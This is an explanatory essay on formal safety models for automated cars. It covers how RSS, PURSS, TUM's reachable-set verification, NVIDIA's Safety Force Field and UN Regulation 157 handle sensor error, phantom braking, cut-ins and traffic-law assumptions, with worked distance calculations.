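A car can allow for measurement error by using the worst values that fit its readings. In the first motorway example, both cars travel at 30 m/s and the safe distance is 83 m. Suppose the car behind measures the leader's speed only to within 1 m/s and the gap only to within 1 m.

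1. The leader might be doing only 29 m/s. It would then stop in 52.6 m instead of 56.3 m, which raises the safe distance to about 87 m.
2. The true gap might be 1 m shorter than the measured one, so the reading must be at least 88 m.

The extra 5 m is a small increase that preserves the guarantee, but larger errors require more distance. If the sensors can overestimate the gap by 10 per cent, the accuracy that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider achievable, the reading must be about 96 m. Errors in distance can also produce errors in speed. A system that calculates speed from two distance readings half a second apart, each up to 1 m out, may be wrong by 4 m/s. The required reading is then about 98 m.

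Engineers can also use the method in *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (2021) to find how much sensor error an existing design tolerates. They first model the controller as if its readings were exact, then add a stated error to the model and make the controller safe despite it. In the paper's motorway example, a car that keeps a measured gap of 90 m, with an error of up to 1 m, can tolerate an error of at most about 1.6 m/s in the measured speed of the car ahead.

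The cars have much less room for error sideways. With Intel's values, two cars driving straight need a gap of 73 cm, and cars centred in adjacent 3 m lanes are 1 m apart. If the ego vehicle can't rule out that the other car is drifting inwards at 0.1 m/s, it needs 98 cm. A position error of more than 2 cm then makes ordinary passing a breach. A designer who wants the car to pass others must either assume better sensors than the car has or weaken the other assumptions. Koopman and colleagues similarly conclude that, for RSS in general, covering the worst uncertainty may leave a car much less freedom, and that in some situations no guarantee is possible.

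### Putting the uncertainty into the rule

A fixed limit on the error has to suit both a clear morning and a wet night. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, in *PURSS*, a proposal from 2020 whose title is short for "perceptual uncertainty" and RSS, let the margin change with how certain the car is. Three of the six authors, including Weast, worked at Intel. The method has three steps:

1. The perception software reports every scene it considers credible, together with a confidence level, the probability that the true scene is among them. A person at the roadside might be standing still or starting to walk, for example.
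2. The RSS rules are adapted to accept a range or a list where they previously took a single value. If the software can't tell two classes of object apart, it uses a broader class that includes both.
3. The car may do only what would be safe in every scene on the list.

In the paper's example, the lead car's speed is measured at 30 m/s with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. The paper gives the ranges for 68 and 95 per cent. The last row of the table and all the distances are calculated from the same example, assuming normally distributed errors.

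| Confidence | Possible speed of the leader (m/s) | Safe distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed known exactly | 30 | 83 |
| 68 per cent | 29 to 31 | 87 |
| 95 per cent | 28 to 32 | 90 |
| All but one in a billion | 23.9 to 36.1 | 104 |

Salay and colleagues say the benefit is that the car can be made as safe as anyone wants, in exchange for slower progress. In the last row of the table, near-certainty takes only 21 m more than perfect knowledge, but that figure is right only if errors of six standard deviations are as rare as the normal distribution predicts. Real sensors can make large errors much more often than that, for instance by locking on to the wrong vehicle.

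The confidence level also applies to each measurement, not to each hour of driving. The planner in the RSS paper makes a new decision ten times a second. If it used a new measurement for each decision, at 95 per cent confidence, the car ahead would be slower than the assumed range about 900 times an hour. Nearly all of these errors would be harmless, because a crash also requires the car ahead to brake hard at that moment.

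*Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, a set of slides by Czarnecki from about the same time, shows how the required confidence can depend on what is at stake. The car must know whether something is blocking its lane, and how far away it is to within 5 cm, with an error rate of one in a billion. It can tolerate a higher error rate, one in 10,000, in judging whether the obstruction is a moving vehicle. If it can't tell, it treats the obstruction as stationary and stops, so it needs this distinction for a smooth ride but not for safety. Czarnecki nevertheless concluded that nobody could yet assure machine learning to the level that collision avoidance requires.

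Later designs set the margin in other ways. In *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022) choose an acceptable risk and enlarge the RSS distances until the probability that they are too short falls below it. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) estimate a range for each error probability from a limited set of labelled examples, rather than treating it as known, and block any action that could be unsafe within those ranges. With fewer examples the ranges are wider, so the car has to be more careful.

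A test on a full-size vehicle gives some practical support to this kind of method. *Risk Aware Safe Control with Multi-Modal Sensing for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) presents a method that combines uncertain position estimates from several sources and limits the car's actions according to the average of the worst outcomes. The paper reports an obstacle-crossing experiment with the vehicle and a comparison with other methods under low noise, poor GPS and biased radio messages about obstacles. The method did better than the others in all three conditions, and its advantage grew as the errors did. The study did not model a complete loss of signal.

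These methods depend on the car estimating its own uncertainty correctly. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety filter that enlarges its margin smoothly when readings look unfamiliar, which avoids sudden manoeuvres. If the filter underestimates the uncertainty, the margin is too small and the guarantee fails. According to the review, nobody has yet worked out systematically how the guarantees of such filters combine with the uncertainty of the perception software that supplies their input.

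### Braking for objects that are not there

A car with a cautious rule for deciding whether an object exists misses fewer real obstacles but detects more that aren't there. Suppose a car receives a faint radar echo from its lane, and only one in 1,000 such echoes comes from a real obstacle. If the car may continue only when the chance of an obstacle is at most one in a billion, it has to brake for every such echo, even though 999 in 1,000 are false alarms.

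The same conflict arises when two sensor channels disagree. Suppose each channel misses a real obstacle once in 10,000 hours, reports a nonexistent one equally often, and fails independently of the others.

| The car brakes when | Hours per miss | Hours per ghost |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two channels reports an obstacle | 100 million | 5,000 |
| Both channels report it | 5,000 | 100 million |
| Two of three channels report it | 33 million | 33 million |

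Mobileye has a camera channel and a separate radar and lidar channel, and states that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two channels' probabilities. This holds only if either channel alone can make the car respond, as in the first row. In a fleet of a million cars, each driven 300 hours a year, the rates in that row would produce three misses and 60,000 ghosts a year. The three-way vote in the RSS paper avoids this imbalance, but it requires a third channel independent of the other two.

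Mobileye's two accounts also differ on how much ghosts matter. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues count them towards the target of one mistake in a billion hours, and warn that braking hard for no reason at high speed can be dangerous when a car is behind. Weast, who was also a vice-president at Mobileye, describes ghosts as merely uncomfortable as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. The usual following distance in Germany shows that many drivers don't.

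RSS permits a car to brake for a ghost at up to the maximum rate and makes the driver behind responsible for any resulting crash. A manufacturer mainly concerned with liability therefore has a reason to tolerate ghosts more than misses, which may lead to crashes that are the manufacturer's fault.

On 16 February 2022, the US regulator NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of unexpected braking in Tesla's 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y, an estimated 416,000 cars (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022). It had received 354 complaints, none of which reported a crash. The evaluation concerned driver-assistance features under human supervision, including adaptive cruise control and Autopilot, but not automatic emergency braking.

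The agency closed the evaluation more than four years later, on 29 June 2026, without requiring action from Tesla. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the closing document, covers 695,000 cars and 1,182 complaints to the agency. Cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at motorway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA identified no collisions. After Tesla changed its software in early 2022, complaints fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The agency considered the demonstrated hazard low but said it had not ruled out a defect.

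Some of Tesla's data was consistent with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. This is weak evidence that a second kind of sensor helps suppress ghost objects, because media coverage and a recall also affected the number of complaints.

The record is better evidence about brief braking than about full stops. Most Tesla drivers who complained had pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not come to a halt. If a car at 30 m/s loses 20 mph over two seconds, the human driver in the earlier following example needs a gap of only about 10 m. A driverless car has nobody to override the braking, and if it brakes at 8 m/s² until it stops, the same driver needs the 53 m calculated earlier.

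Gentle early braking, as in the preventive system described earlier, would also give a driverless car time to gather more evidence. A car travelling at 30 m/s that detects a faint echo 200 m ahead can brake at 1.5 m/s² for two seconds and still have 143 m left. If the obstacle is real, the car can then stop at about 2.6 m/s². If the echo first appears at 60 m, the car needs almost the whole distance to stop at 8 m/s², so it must decide at once whether to brake.

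### Conditions the sensors have never met

Engineers can measure ordinary sensor noise by comparing readings with known distances, and can then put a limit or a probability on it. They can't do this for an object or condition they haven't thought of and no test has included. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) distinguishes *statistical uncertainty*, which probabilities can describe, from *ontological uncertainty*, where the model leaves out something relevant and nothing in the system reveals the omission.

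Under ISO 21448, the standard for hazards in systems that work as designed, engineers search for conditions that expose a weakness and argue that the undiscovered ones are rare enough. Burton and McDermid point out that the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for "rare enough", and they expect some unknown conditions to remain in any complex system.

A car might slow down when it detects an unfamiliar scene, but Czarnecki judged such detection far from useful in practice. The filters that widen their margin for unfamiliar readings are one attempt at it, but engineers can check the filters' uncertainty estimates only against data they have. Hasuo mentions another possibility, looking for inconsistencies between different types of sensor. This catches an object that confuses the camera but not the radar, though it fails when every sensor misses the object, because there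 is then no inconsistency to find.

Redundancy and long testing can both fail when one condition defeats every subsystem. Suppose a car with three subsystems meets such a condition once in a million hours. A 100,000-hour test has a 90 per cent chance of missing it, so each subsystem may pass with no sign of the problem. On the road, the car would make serious mistakes at least 1,000 times as often as the target allows.

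## Checking a plan against everything others may lawfully do

RSS uses a formula based on one bad sequence of events to calculate a distance, then compares it with the measured gap. In the main alternative, which has no fixed distance, the car computes several times a second every place that each other road user could occupy over the next few seconds. It drives a planned path only if the path stays clear of all those places. The positions a road user could occupy at a given time form its *reachable set*.

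The idea is older than RSS. In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (2014), Althoff and Dolan tried it in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University and limited their safety claim to the uncertainties and behaviours in their model. Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) later linked the model to traffic law. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020), Pek, Manzinger and colleagues call their goal *legal safety*, meaning that an automated car never causes an accident, whatever others do within the traffic rules.

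### Predicting every lawful movement

The group's prediction tool is SPOT, short for "set-based prediction of traffic participants". *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) lists the limits SPOT places on how other road users can move. Some are physical, such as a maximum of 8 m/s² for a car's acceleration and braking. Others come from the international convention on road traffic. SPOT assumes that drivers do not reverse, leave the road, use a lane meant for oncoming traffic or take someone else's right of way, and that they keep a safe distance from the ego vehicle. It allows for speeding of up to 20 per cent above the limit.

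SPOT calculates a separate set of reachable places for each group of limits and keeps only the places in all of them. Each set is an overestimate, so the overlap still contains every lawful movement. If engineers leave out a traffic rule, the predicted set grows and the ego vehicle drives more cautiously. In RSS, by contrast, a missing rule can leave the ego vehicle with no duty.

SPOT accounts for hidden road users by placing imaginary cars, cyclists and pedestrians at the edge of what the sensors can see. An imaginary pedestrian can move in any direction at up to 2 m/s, although the priority rule may still confine them to the pavement.

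### A set that grows over two seconds

If acceleration is the only limit, a car that starts at speed $v$ must be somewhere in a disc at time $t$. The disc's centre is where the car would be at constant speed, and its radius depends on the strongest acceleration or braking, $a$:

$$\text{centre} = vt, \qquad \text{radius} = \tfrac{1}{2}at^2$$

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s on a straight street with a limit of 50 km/h. The table applies the published formulas and default values to the car's midpoint. (Like the other examples in this section without a named source, it is an original calculation.)

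| Time | Nearest position | Farthest position | Sideways reach before the lane rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4.0 m | 5.6 m | 1 m |
| 1 s | 6.0 m | 12.4 m | 4 m |
| 1.5 s | 6.3 m | 20.2 m | 9 m |
| 2 s | 6.3 m | 28.5 m | 16 m |

The nearest position stays at 6.3 m because a car that has braked to a stop there may not reverse. The farthest position after two seconds would be 36 m, but it is closer under SPOT's assumptions that engines accelerate less strongly at higher speeds and that this driver will not exceed 60 km/h. The set of possible positions is less than 2 m long after half a second and 22 m long after two seconds. Within one second, it also reaches into the next lane.

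If this car is oncoming and 40 m from the point where the ego vehicle plans to turn left across its path, the car would reach that point in 4 seconds at its present speed. It could lawfully speed up and get there in about 2.7 seconds, so the ego vehicle may turn only if it will be clear by then.

### Keeping a verified way to stop

Because the sets grow so quickly, a plan that covers many seconds will usually run into one. Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, therefore verifies only the beginning of each plan:

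1. The planning software proposes a path, and SPOT predicts what everyone else could lawfully do.
2. The safety software finds the last moment on the path from which the car can still escape.
3. It calculates a fallback path from that moment. The fallback must end with the car stopped in a safe place or following another car at a safe distance.
4. If it finds a fallback, the car may drive the plan up to that moment. Otherwise, the car carries out the fallback from the previous round.

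As in RSS, the proof is by induction and doesn't depend on how the planning software works. The car starts in a safe state, such as parked, and always has a fallback in memory. An old fallback remains valid because the earlier prediction already covered everything others could lawfully have done since. Unlike the basic response in RSS, the fallback is a path calculated for the actual scene, so it can be a swerve.

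*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains that a comfortable fallback stop takes longer, so the prediction has to extend further ahead and the car is more likely to seem over-cautious. At 50 km/h, a car stops in 1.7 seconds at 8 m/s² and in 3.5 seconds at 4 m/s², the paper's compromise. At 3.5 seconds, the disc around every other car has four times the radius it had at 1.7 seconds.

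### Tests on a track and in Munich traffic

Over two days in August 2018, Pek ran 127 tests with a BMW on a closed track. Some used a planner designed to choose random speeds and ignore a foam car in the road. In one run, the BMW accelerated to about 10 m/s towards the foam car before the fallback stopped it directly in front. In others, it swerved with sideways acceleration of up to 4.8 m/s². The tests show that a real car can carry out these fallbacks, but they provide little evidence of how well the prediction works, because Pek simulated all the moving road users.

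Pek also applied the method to traffic recorded in and around Munich. In a left turn across oncoming cars and a cycle lane, the software could not verify the turn for about three seconds, and the fallback stopped the car at the junction. Once a cyclist had passed, the car turned ahead of the oncoming traffic. It also turned safely with a planner that ignored other road users, but braked at up to 6 m/s². Recorded drivers cannot react to the car, so the test doesn't show how a driver behind would have responded to that braking.

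To find out how often the software would intervene, Pek used four commuter drives of 17 km each, recorded on 13 March 2019. A human drove, and the software later checked whether the car would still have a fallback if the driver's current steering and braking were held for six seconds. On the drive with the most failures, 6,056 of 6,157 checks succeeded. Pek examined the other 101 individually.

| Cause | Failures | Pek's verdict |
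|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the car in front | 26 | Justified |
| Very uncertain sensor data | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly in the road | 3 | Justified |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the software | 33 | Unjustified |
| Error in the path calculation | 14 | Unjustified |
| Another car leaving the mapped area | 7 | Unjustified |

At 4.7 checks a second, these failures add up to about 21 seconds of a 21-minute drive. This is good evidence that a car using the method can keep moving in city traffic, but much weaker evidence about crashes. Pek reports that no unsafe situation passed the check, but that follows from his definitions, which count a situation as safe if it meets the legal specification.

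The check runs fast enough for use on the road. It took about 20 milliseconds for the prediction and 16 for the fallback, while new sensor data arrived roughly every 200 milliseconds. Koschi and Althoff measured an average of 10 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 12, for predicting two seconds ahead on the same route.

### When a broken rule comes to light too late

SPOT predicts only lawful behaviour until it observes a violation. It then removes assumptions for that road user alone, according to CommonRoad's *SPOT*, the tool's web page. It changes only the assumption about the rule that the person broke. If a driver is 30 per cent over the speed limit, SPOT raises the speed it assumes for him but still predicts that he will stop at a red light. Pek told Inverse, an online magazine, "You're 100 percent safe against legal safety". The guarantee does not cover someone who deliberately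 drives into traffic.

Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a junction on green at 50 km/h. Another car approaches from the side at the same speed, facing a red light, and doesn't brake. The other car's stop line is 5 m from the ego vehicle's path. Until that car crosses the line it has broken no rule, so the software predicts that it will stay out of the junction. If the ego vehicle is 8 m from the crossing point when the other car crosses the line, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s², it hits the other car at about 41 km/h. The stored fallback may not help, because the software calculated it assuming the other car would stop.

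The violation was certain well before that. At 50 km/h a car needs 12 m to stop at 8 m/s², so the other driver could no longer obey the light almost a second before reaching the line. If the ego vehicle had responded then, it would have stopped nearly 4 m short of the crossing point. But Koschi and Althoff's published test checks whether a road user is breaking a rule now, not whether they can still obey it. Read literally, their formulas even remove the car from the prediction, because SPOT keeps only places that are both physically reachable and lawful, and a car that can't stop before the line soon has none. A careful programmer would probably notice this, but the proof doesn't require them to.

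In a similar case from the Munich recordings, a pedestrian looking at his phone walks along the pavement and suddenly crosses in front of the car. The legal model forbids this crossing, but Pek lifted the ban before the man stepped out, and the fallback then slowed the car in time. Pek acknowledges that a fatal accident could otherwise happen, and suggests that a separate prediction module could decide when to lift such rules. The guarantee would then depend on that module correctly predicting who is about to break the law.

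Koschi and Althoff's list of what to change after a violation has no entry for the rule about following distance. As long as a tailgater breaks no other rule, the prediction never includes him running into the ego vehicle, so a sudden stop counts as verified however close he is.

### When the predicted sets leave only a stop

Dropping a rule enlarges the predicted set, sometimes so much that no new path is possible. On one of the Munich drives, the map had no lane for a cyclist beside the ego vehicle, so the software assumed he had left the road and dropped the rule keeping him on it. With only the acceleration limit of 3.5 m/s² left, he could move almost 2 m sideways in one second and 7 m in two in the prediction. The software also lacked right-of-way information, so its prediction included an oncoming car turning across the ego vehicle's lane. Koschi and Althoff's planner found no safe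 path, although neither road user had done anything dangerous.

In such a case the car follows its old fallback, which brings it to a stop unless a new plan passes the check first. The longest intervention on Pek's worst drive began when a car ahead turned into a parking area outside the map. The set of positions predicted for that car spread over the ego vehicle's position, and the fallback would have slowed the ego vehicle from 49 to 32 km/h in 1.75 seconds.

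*Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) also finds worst-case sets too conservative, and adapts the prediction to the obstacle's behaviour, which can free a lot of space. If a car has never accelerated or braked harder than 3 m/s², and the software uses that as its limit, the radius of the predicted set after two seconds falls from 16 m to 6 m. The set would then not cover an emergency stop by that car.

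Encoding more of traffic law would also shrink the sets without excluding anything lawful. Right-of-way rules would have removed 33 of the 54 unjustified failures in Pek's table. But traffic law is hard to write as code. Whether a left turn is legal may depend on signals, road markings and priority together, speed limits differ between cities, and new laws take effect on particular dates. A missing rule only makes the car more cautious, but an outdated one can make the set too small by excluding a movement that has become lawful.

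*SanDRA* (2025), which checks driving decisions made by a large language model, applies formal traffic rules to the ego vehicle as well. It uses the most likely movements of other vehicles to rule out unlawful plans, and the full set of predicted movements to rule out collisions. The collision check therefore covers surprising but lawful behaviour, while the ego vehicle's compliance with traffic rules is less certain because it depends on others driving as expected.

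### NVIDIA's Safety Force Field

The chip-maker NVIDIA uses smaller sets. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives every road user a *safety procedure*, which for a car means braking at least as hard as a fixed schedule requires while steadying its course. A car's *claimed set* is all the places it could cover while braking anywhere between this required minimum and as hard as possible. Before two claimed sets overlap, both road users must begin their safety procedures or do something that helps at least as much.

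If the required braking is 4 m/s², the car in the two-second example claims positions between about 6 and 12 m ahead, while its reachable set extends to 28.5 m. The TUM method relies on other drivers to obey traffic law, and NVIDIA's relies on them to brake in time. Like the main RSS theorem, NVIDIA's proof that no collisions occur holds only if everyone complies.

Mobileye publicly accused NVIDIA of imitating its work, but Mobileye's RSS and NVIDIA's model make different assumptions. RSS lets a car accelerate throughout its response time. In NVIDIA's model, Nistér and colleagues leave response time out of the rule and require each manufacturer to add a margin for its own system's delay, so a car that reacts quickly gains no extra time to accelerate.

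They also don't base the duty to respond on which gap became too small last. After a reckless cut-in, the car behind must brake or swerve away as soon as the claimed sets overlap, even though the other driver is to blame. RSS, by contrast, required no braking for the first 2.5 seconds in the earlier cut-in example. Because NVIDIA's model considers lengthwise and sideways movement together, it lets a car edge diagonally into a slow queue when neither gap would be safe on its own.

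NVIDIA's software handles right of way in a separate layer from the Safety Force Field, so the ego vehicle must brake for a pedestrian who steps out against a red light just as it would for one with priority. But a car can drive into a junction, stop there and block the crossing traffic without violating the Safety Force Field. Nistér and colleagues accept this because they don't want basic collision avoidance to depend on reading a traffic light correctly.

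Nistér and colleagues hold that a car in front must keep its right to brake, and they expect the limit on braking to be whatever is physically possible. A human driver 60 m behind an automated car on the motorway is therefore no better protected than under RSS if that car brakes to a needless full stop.

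## Two sets of rules in force: UN Regulation 157 and IEEE 2846

Companies and university groups proposed the models described so far, and each chose its own figures for braking, reaction time and speeding. Two published sets of rules cover the same assumptions. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, is binding in the countries that apply it and includes specific figures. IEEE 2846, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists what a safety model must make assumptions about but lets developers choose the figures.

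### When a car must avoid a cut-in

Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane for long periods without the driver's help. They may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The regulation entered into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. The first version limited speed to 60 km/h. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the version in force since January 2023, allows up to 130 km/h.

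Under this version, the automated car must avoid a collision with a slower vehicle that cuts in if the time to collision is long enough:

$$TTC > \frac{v_{rel}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

Here $v_{rel}$ is the difference in speed. The time to collision counts from the moment when the outside of the other vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 m over the lane marking. The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s² until the speeds match, and the second allows 0.35 seconds before that braking starts. Multiplying both sides by $v_{rel}$ turns the limit into a gap:

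$$d > \frac{v_{rel}^2}{12} + 0.35\,v_{rel}$$

| Automated car | Other vehicle | Time to collision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 40 km/h | 0.81 s | 4.5 m |
| 130 km/h | 80 km/h | 1.51 s | 20.9 m |

(These distances and the other examples in this section without a named source are original calculations.) The requirement applies only if the other vehicle holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the tyre reaches the 0.3 m point. The automated car therefore has at least 1.07 seconds between the first visible movement and full braking.

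With the values from the first motorway example, RSS gives safe distances of 42 m and 164 m for the same two pairs of speeds. The UN figures are so much shorter because RSS distances are used to assign blame, so a driver who cuts in any closer is responsible for a resulting crash. If the gap is larger than the UN figure, the automated car must prevent the crash, whoever is to blame.

This makes the UN rule stricter than the basic RSS rule in some cases. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 25 m/s drifts slowly into the lane ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 30 m/s. The gap is still 5.9 m when the car's tyre is 0.3 m over the line. That is more than the UN limit of 3.8 m for those speeds, so the ego vehicle would have to avoid the collision, whereas the basic RSS rule allowed it to drive on into the other car.

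The rule for ordinary following is stricter still. The automated car must avoid hitting a leader that brakes as hard as it physically can, not just one that brakes up to an assumed maximum. For speeds up to 60 km/h, the regulation also sets minimum time gaps, which rise to 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 m, at 60 km/h. Above that speed, the car must keep the following distance required by the country it is driving in.

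### Closer cut-ins

Suppose the vehicle at 40 km/h enters the lane only 4 m ahead of the automated car at 60 km/h. The gap is below the 4.5 m limit, so the formula doesn't require the automated car to avoid a collision. If the car waits 0.35 seconds before braking, it has about 2 m left and can still avoid a collision by braking at 7.5 m/s², which many cars can do on a dry road.

It also doesn't need to wait that long. If it starts braking 0.3 seconds after the sideways movement becomes visible, and the movement has been visible for the minimum 0.72 seconds when the tyre reaches the 0.3 m point, it still has 6.3 m, and braking at 2.4 m/s² is enough. The formula therefore excuses some crashes that a fast system could prevent with moderate braking. But cars often wander within their lanes, so a system that responded this quickly and treated every drift as a cut-in would brake for many vehicles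 that were staying in their lanes.

Neither specific rule covers a driver who cuts in at the automated car's speed and then brakes. The cut-in formula applies only while that driver holds a steady lower speed, and the rule on braking leaders doesn't apply if the cut-in has left less than the minimum following distance. If both cars are doing 60 km/h, and the other enters 15 m ahead and brakes at 8 m/s², an automated car that brakes equally hard half a second later stops with almost 7 m to spare, but one that takes a full second hits the other car without breaking either specific rule.

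More general duties cover part of the gap. The system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and it must avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another. The second duty is nearly the same as rule 5 of RSS. The original version, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), also required that, in conditions outside the specific rules, the car minimise risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could.

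The corresponding paragraphs of the 2023 version no longer contain that sentence. They allow for the car not fully succeeding in other conditions, but forbid it to switch off or unreasonably change its control strategy. The comparison with a human remains in an annex, which defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manual vehicle driven competently and carefully. Whether a manufacturer must prevent a crash after a 4 m cut-in therefore depends largely on what a competent and careful driver could have done.

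The rule for pedestrians is similar, although they should not be on these roads. The car must avoid someone who crosses in full view at up to 5 km/h, if the car is travelling at no more than 60 km/h. Above that speed, it only has to reduce the potential for a collision. The woman running at 10 km/h in the earlier RSS example would be too fast for the specific rule to apply.

### Two competent and careful drivers

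Annex 3 of the regulation describes two simulated drivers used to separate preventable crashes from unpreventable ones. The first represents an attentive person in a car with driver assistance and responds only by braking. The second anticipates a conflict and brakes in proportion to it.

| | First driver | Second driver |
|---|---|---|
| Notices a cut-in when | The other car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | The other car is moving towards the driver's path and looks set to reach it before the driver has passed |
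| Delay before braking | 0.4 s to judge the risk, then 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Braking | Builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774g (7.6 m/s²) | Up to 4 m/s² as a precaution, up to 6 m/s² if the gap is critical |

The first driver treats a cut-in as dangerous when the time to collision is under 2 seconds. The second uses a distance formula close to RSS's, with the other car braking at up to 7 m/s². At 60 km/h behind a car doing 40 km/h, this driver slows gently when the gap is below about 42 m and brakes at the full 4 m/s² below about 29 m. It brakes harder once the gap falls to about 8 m, based on a second formula that assumes the other car keeps its speed.

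The two drivers can judge the same event differently. Suppose both cars are 2 m wide and centred in 3.5 m lanes. One is travelling at 60 km/h. The other is 10 m ahead, travelling at 40 km/h, when it starts to move sideways into the first car's lane at a steady 1 m/s.

- The first driver notices after 0.375 seconds and starts braking after about 1.5 seconds, with 1.5 m left. The cars collide with a speed difference of 18 km/h, so the crash counts as unpreventable.
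- The second driver starts braking after 0.75 seconds, with 5.8 m left. Even at 4 m/s², the cars stop closing with about 1 m to spare, so the crash counts as preventable.
- Without any braking, the gap would be 4.2 m when the tyre is 0.3 m over the line. This is just below the limit of 4.5 m, so the cut-in formula excuses a collision.

The annex says that manufacturers and authorities can use these two models as guidance, but it doesn't say which one takes precedence when their results differ. A manufacturer whose car crashed in this example could cite the first model, even though the second shows that a human with ordinary brakes and a normal reaction time could have prevented the crash by paying attention to the sideways movement earlier. The annex also says that automated systems are expected to prevent some crashes that the simulated humans cannot, but an inspector can do little to enforce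 an expectation.

For ordinary following, the regulation already requires more than the first driver can manage. If the car ahead is travelling at 60 km/h and brakes at 1g, this driver needs a gap of about 28 m to avoid a collision, slightly more than the minimum following distance of 26.7 m. The automated car must avoid the collision anyway, which it can do because it reacts faster. The physics of a cut-in would allow regulators to require a machine's reaction time there too.

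A simulation can't show what real people do in such moments. The most useful test would put the model in the place of real drivers who avoided a crash when someone cut in very close, using recordings of those near-crashes. If the model crashes where people didn't, the line between preventable and unpreventable is too lenient. Recordings of ordinary traffic are much less useful, because almost any model avoids a crash in them.

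Both simulated drivers also capture only part of what "competent and careful" suggests. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a careful driver as one who obeys traffic law, anticipates hazards and drives defensively, and a competent driver as one with the skill and judgement to control the car. Its example is an automated car that parks across two spaces without hitting anything. A measure based on time to collision would not detect a fault, but the parking is not competent. On a motorway, a careful driver might have noticed the slow lorry ahead of the other car and made room before that car began to move over. The regulation calls for anticipation in general terms, but its numerical criteria apply only once the other car starts to move sideways.

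### Limits on what the car may demand of others

When the automated car itself changes lanes, it should aim not to make a vehicle approaching from behind slow down. If traffic makes slowing necessary, the approaching vehicle must not need to brake harder than 3 m/s², and the gap must never fall below the distance the automated car covers in one second. The approaching driver gets 0.4 seconds to react after the automated car's tyre crosses the line if the automated car had the approaching vehicle fully in view for at least a second while moving sideways towards the line, and 1.4 seconds otherwise.

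For an automated car at 20 m/s that pulls out in front of a human at 30 m/s, this gives

$$10 \times 0.4 + \frac{10^2}{2 \times 3} + 20 \times 1 \approx 41\ \text{m}$$

RSS required 114 m in the same example with a half-second response time. The regulation requires less braking from the human than RSS does (3 m/s² rather than 4), but it assumes the automated car won't brake hard afterwards. Once the human has slowed to 20 m/s, the two cars may be only 20 m apart. If the automated car then brakes at 8 m/s² for an object that isn't there, a human who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s² hits it while going about 46 km/h faster.

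The regulation partly protects against this. It allows emergency manoeuvres only when braking at less than 5 m/s² could not avoid a collision, and it requires the car to restore a lost following distance without harsh braking. These rules resemble the separate braking limit for the ego vehicle that the original RSS lacks and, like that limit, do not help with false alarms.

The automated car must also assume that a vehicle is approaching from just beyond the range of its rear sensors, at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. If the automated car is doing 100 km/h, rear sensors with a range of 81 m are enough for a vehicle at 160 km/h. But on a stretch of German motorway without a speed limit, a driver may lawfully approach at 200 km/h. To avoid a collision, that driver would have to brake at 5.5 m/s² within 0.4 seconds, or at more than 9 m/s² after 1.4 seconds,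 even though the automated car had complied with the rule.

### How the negotiators chose the numbers

Governments and industry bodies negotiated these values over several months. *UN Regulation No. 157*, a page on the vehicle rule-making tracker GlobalAutoRegs, lists the papers they submitted in January 2020. Japan proposed thresholds for the cut-in test. CLEPA and OICA, which represent parts suppliers and carmakers, commented on the proposed deceleration limits, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre commented on the tests.

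In February, Germany's expert explained the reasons for the cut-in requirements, and GlobalAutoRegs records that the terms in the formula were still open. The treaty record dates the regulation to 24 June of the same year. A figure such as 0.35 seconds looks more like a measured fact in the final text than it did four months earlier. A negotiated figure can still be sound, and the negotiators knew what brakes and sensors could do, but drivers who share the road with these cars also have an interest in the result.

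### The wider UN regulation

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted rules for fully automated driving on all kinds of road. According to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald, the forum held separate votes on identical requirements under two agreements. The 62 parties to the first, from 1958, accept each other's vehicle approvals. The second, from 1998, includes the United States, China and Canada and has no such mutual recognition.

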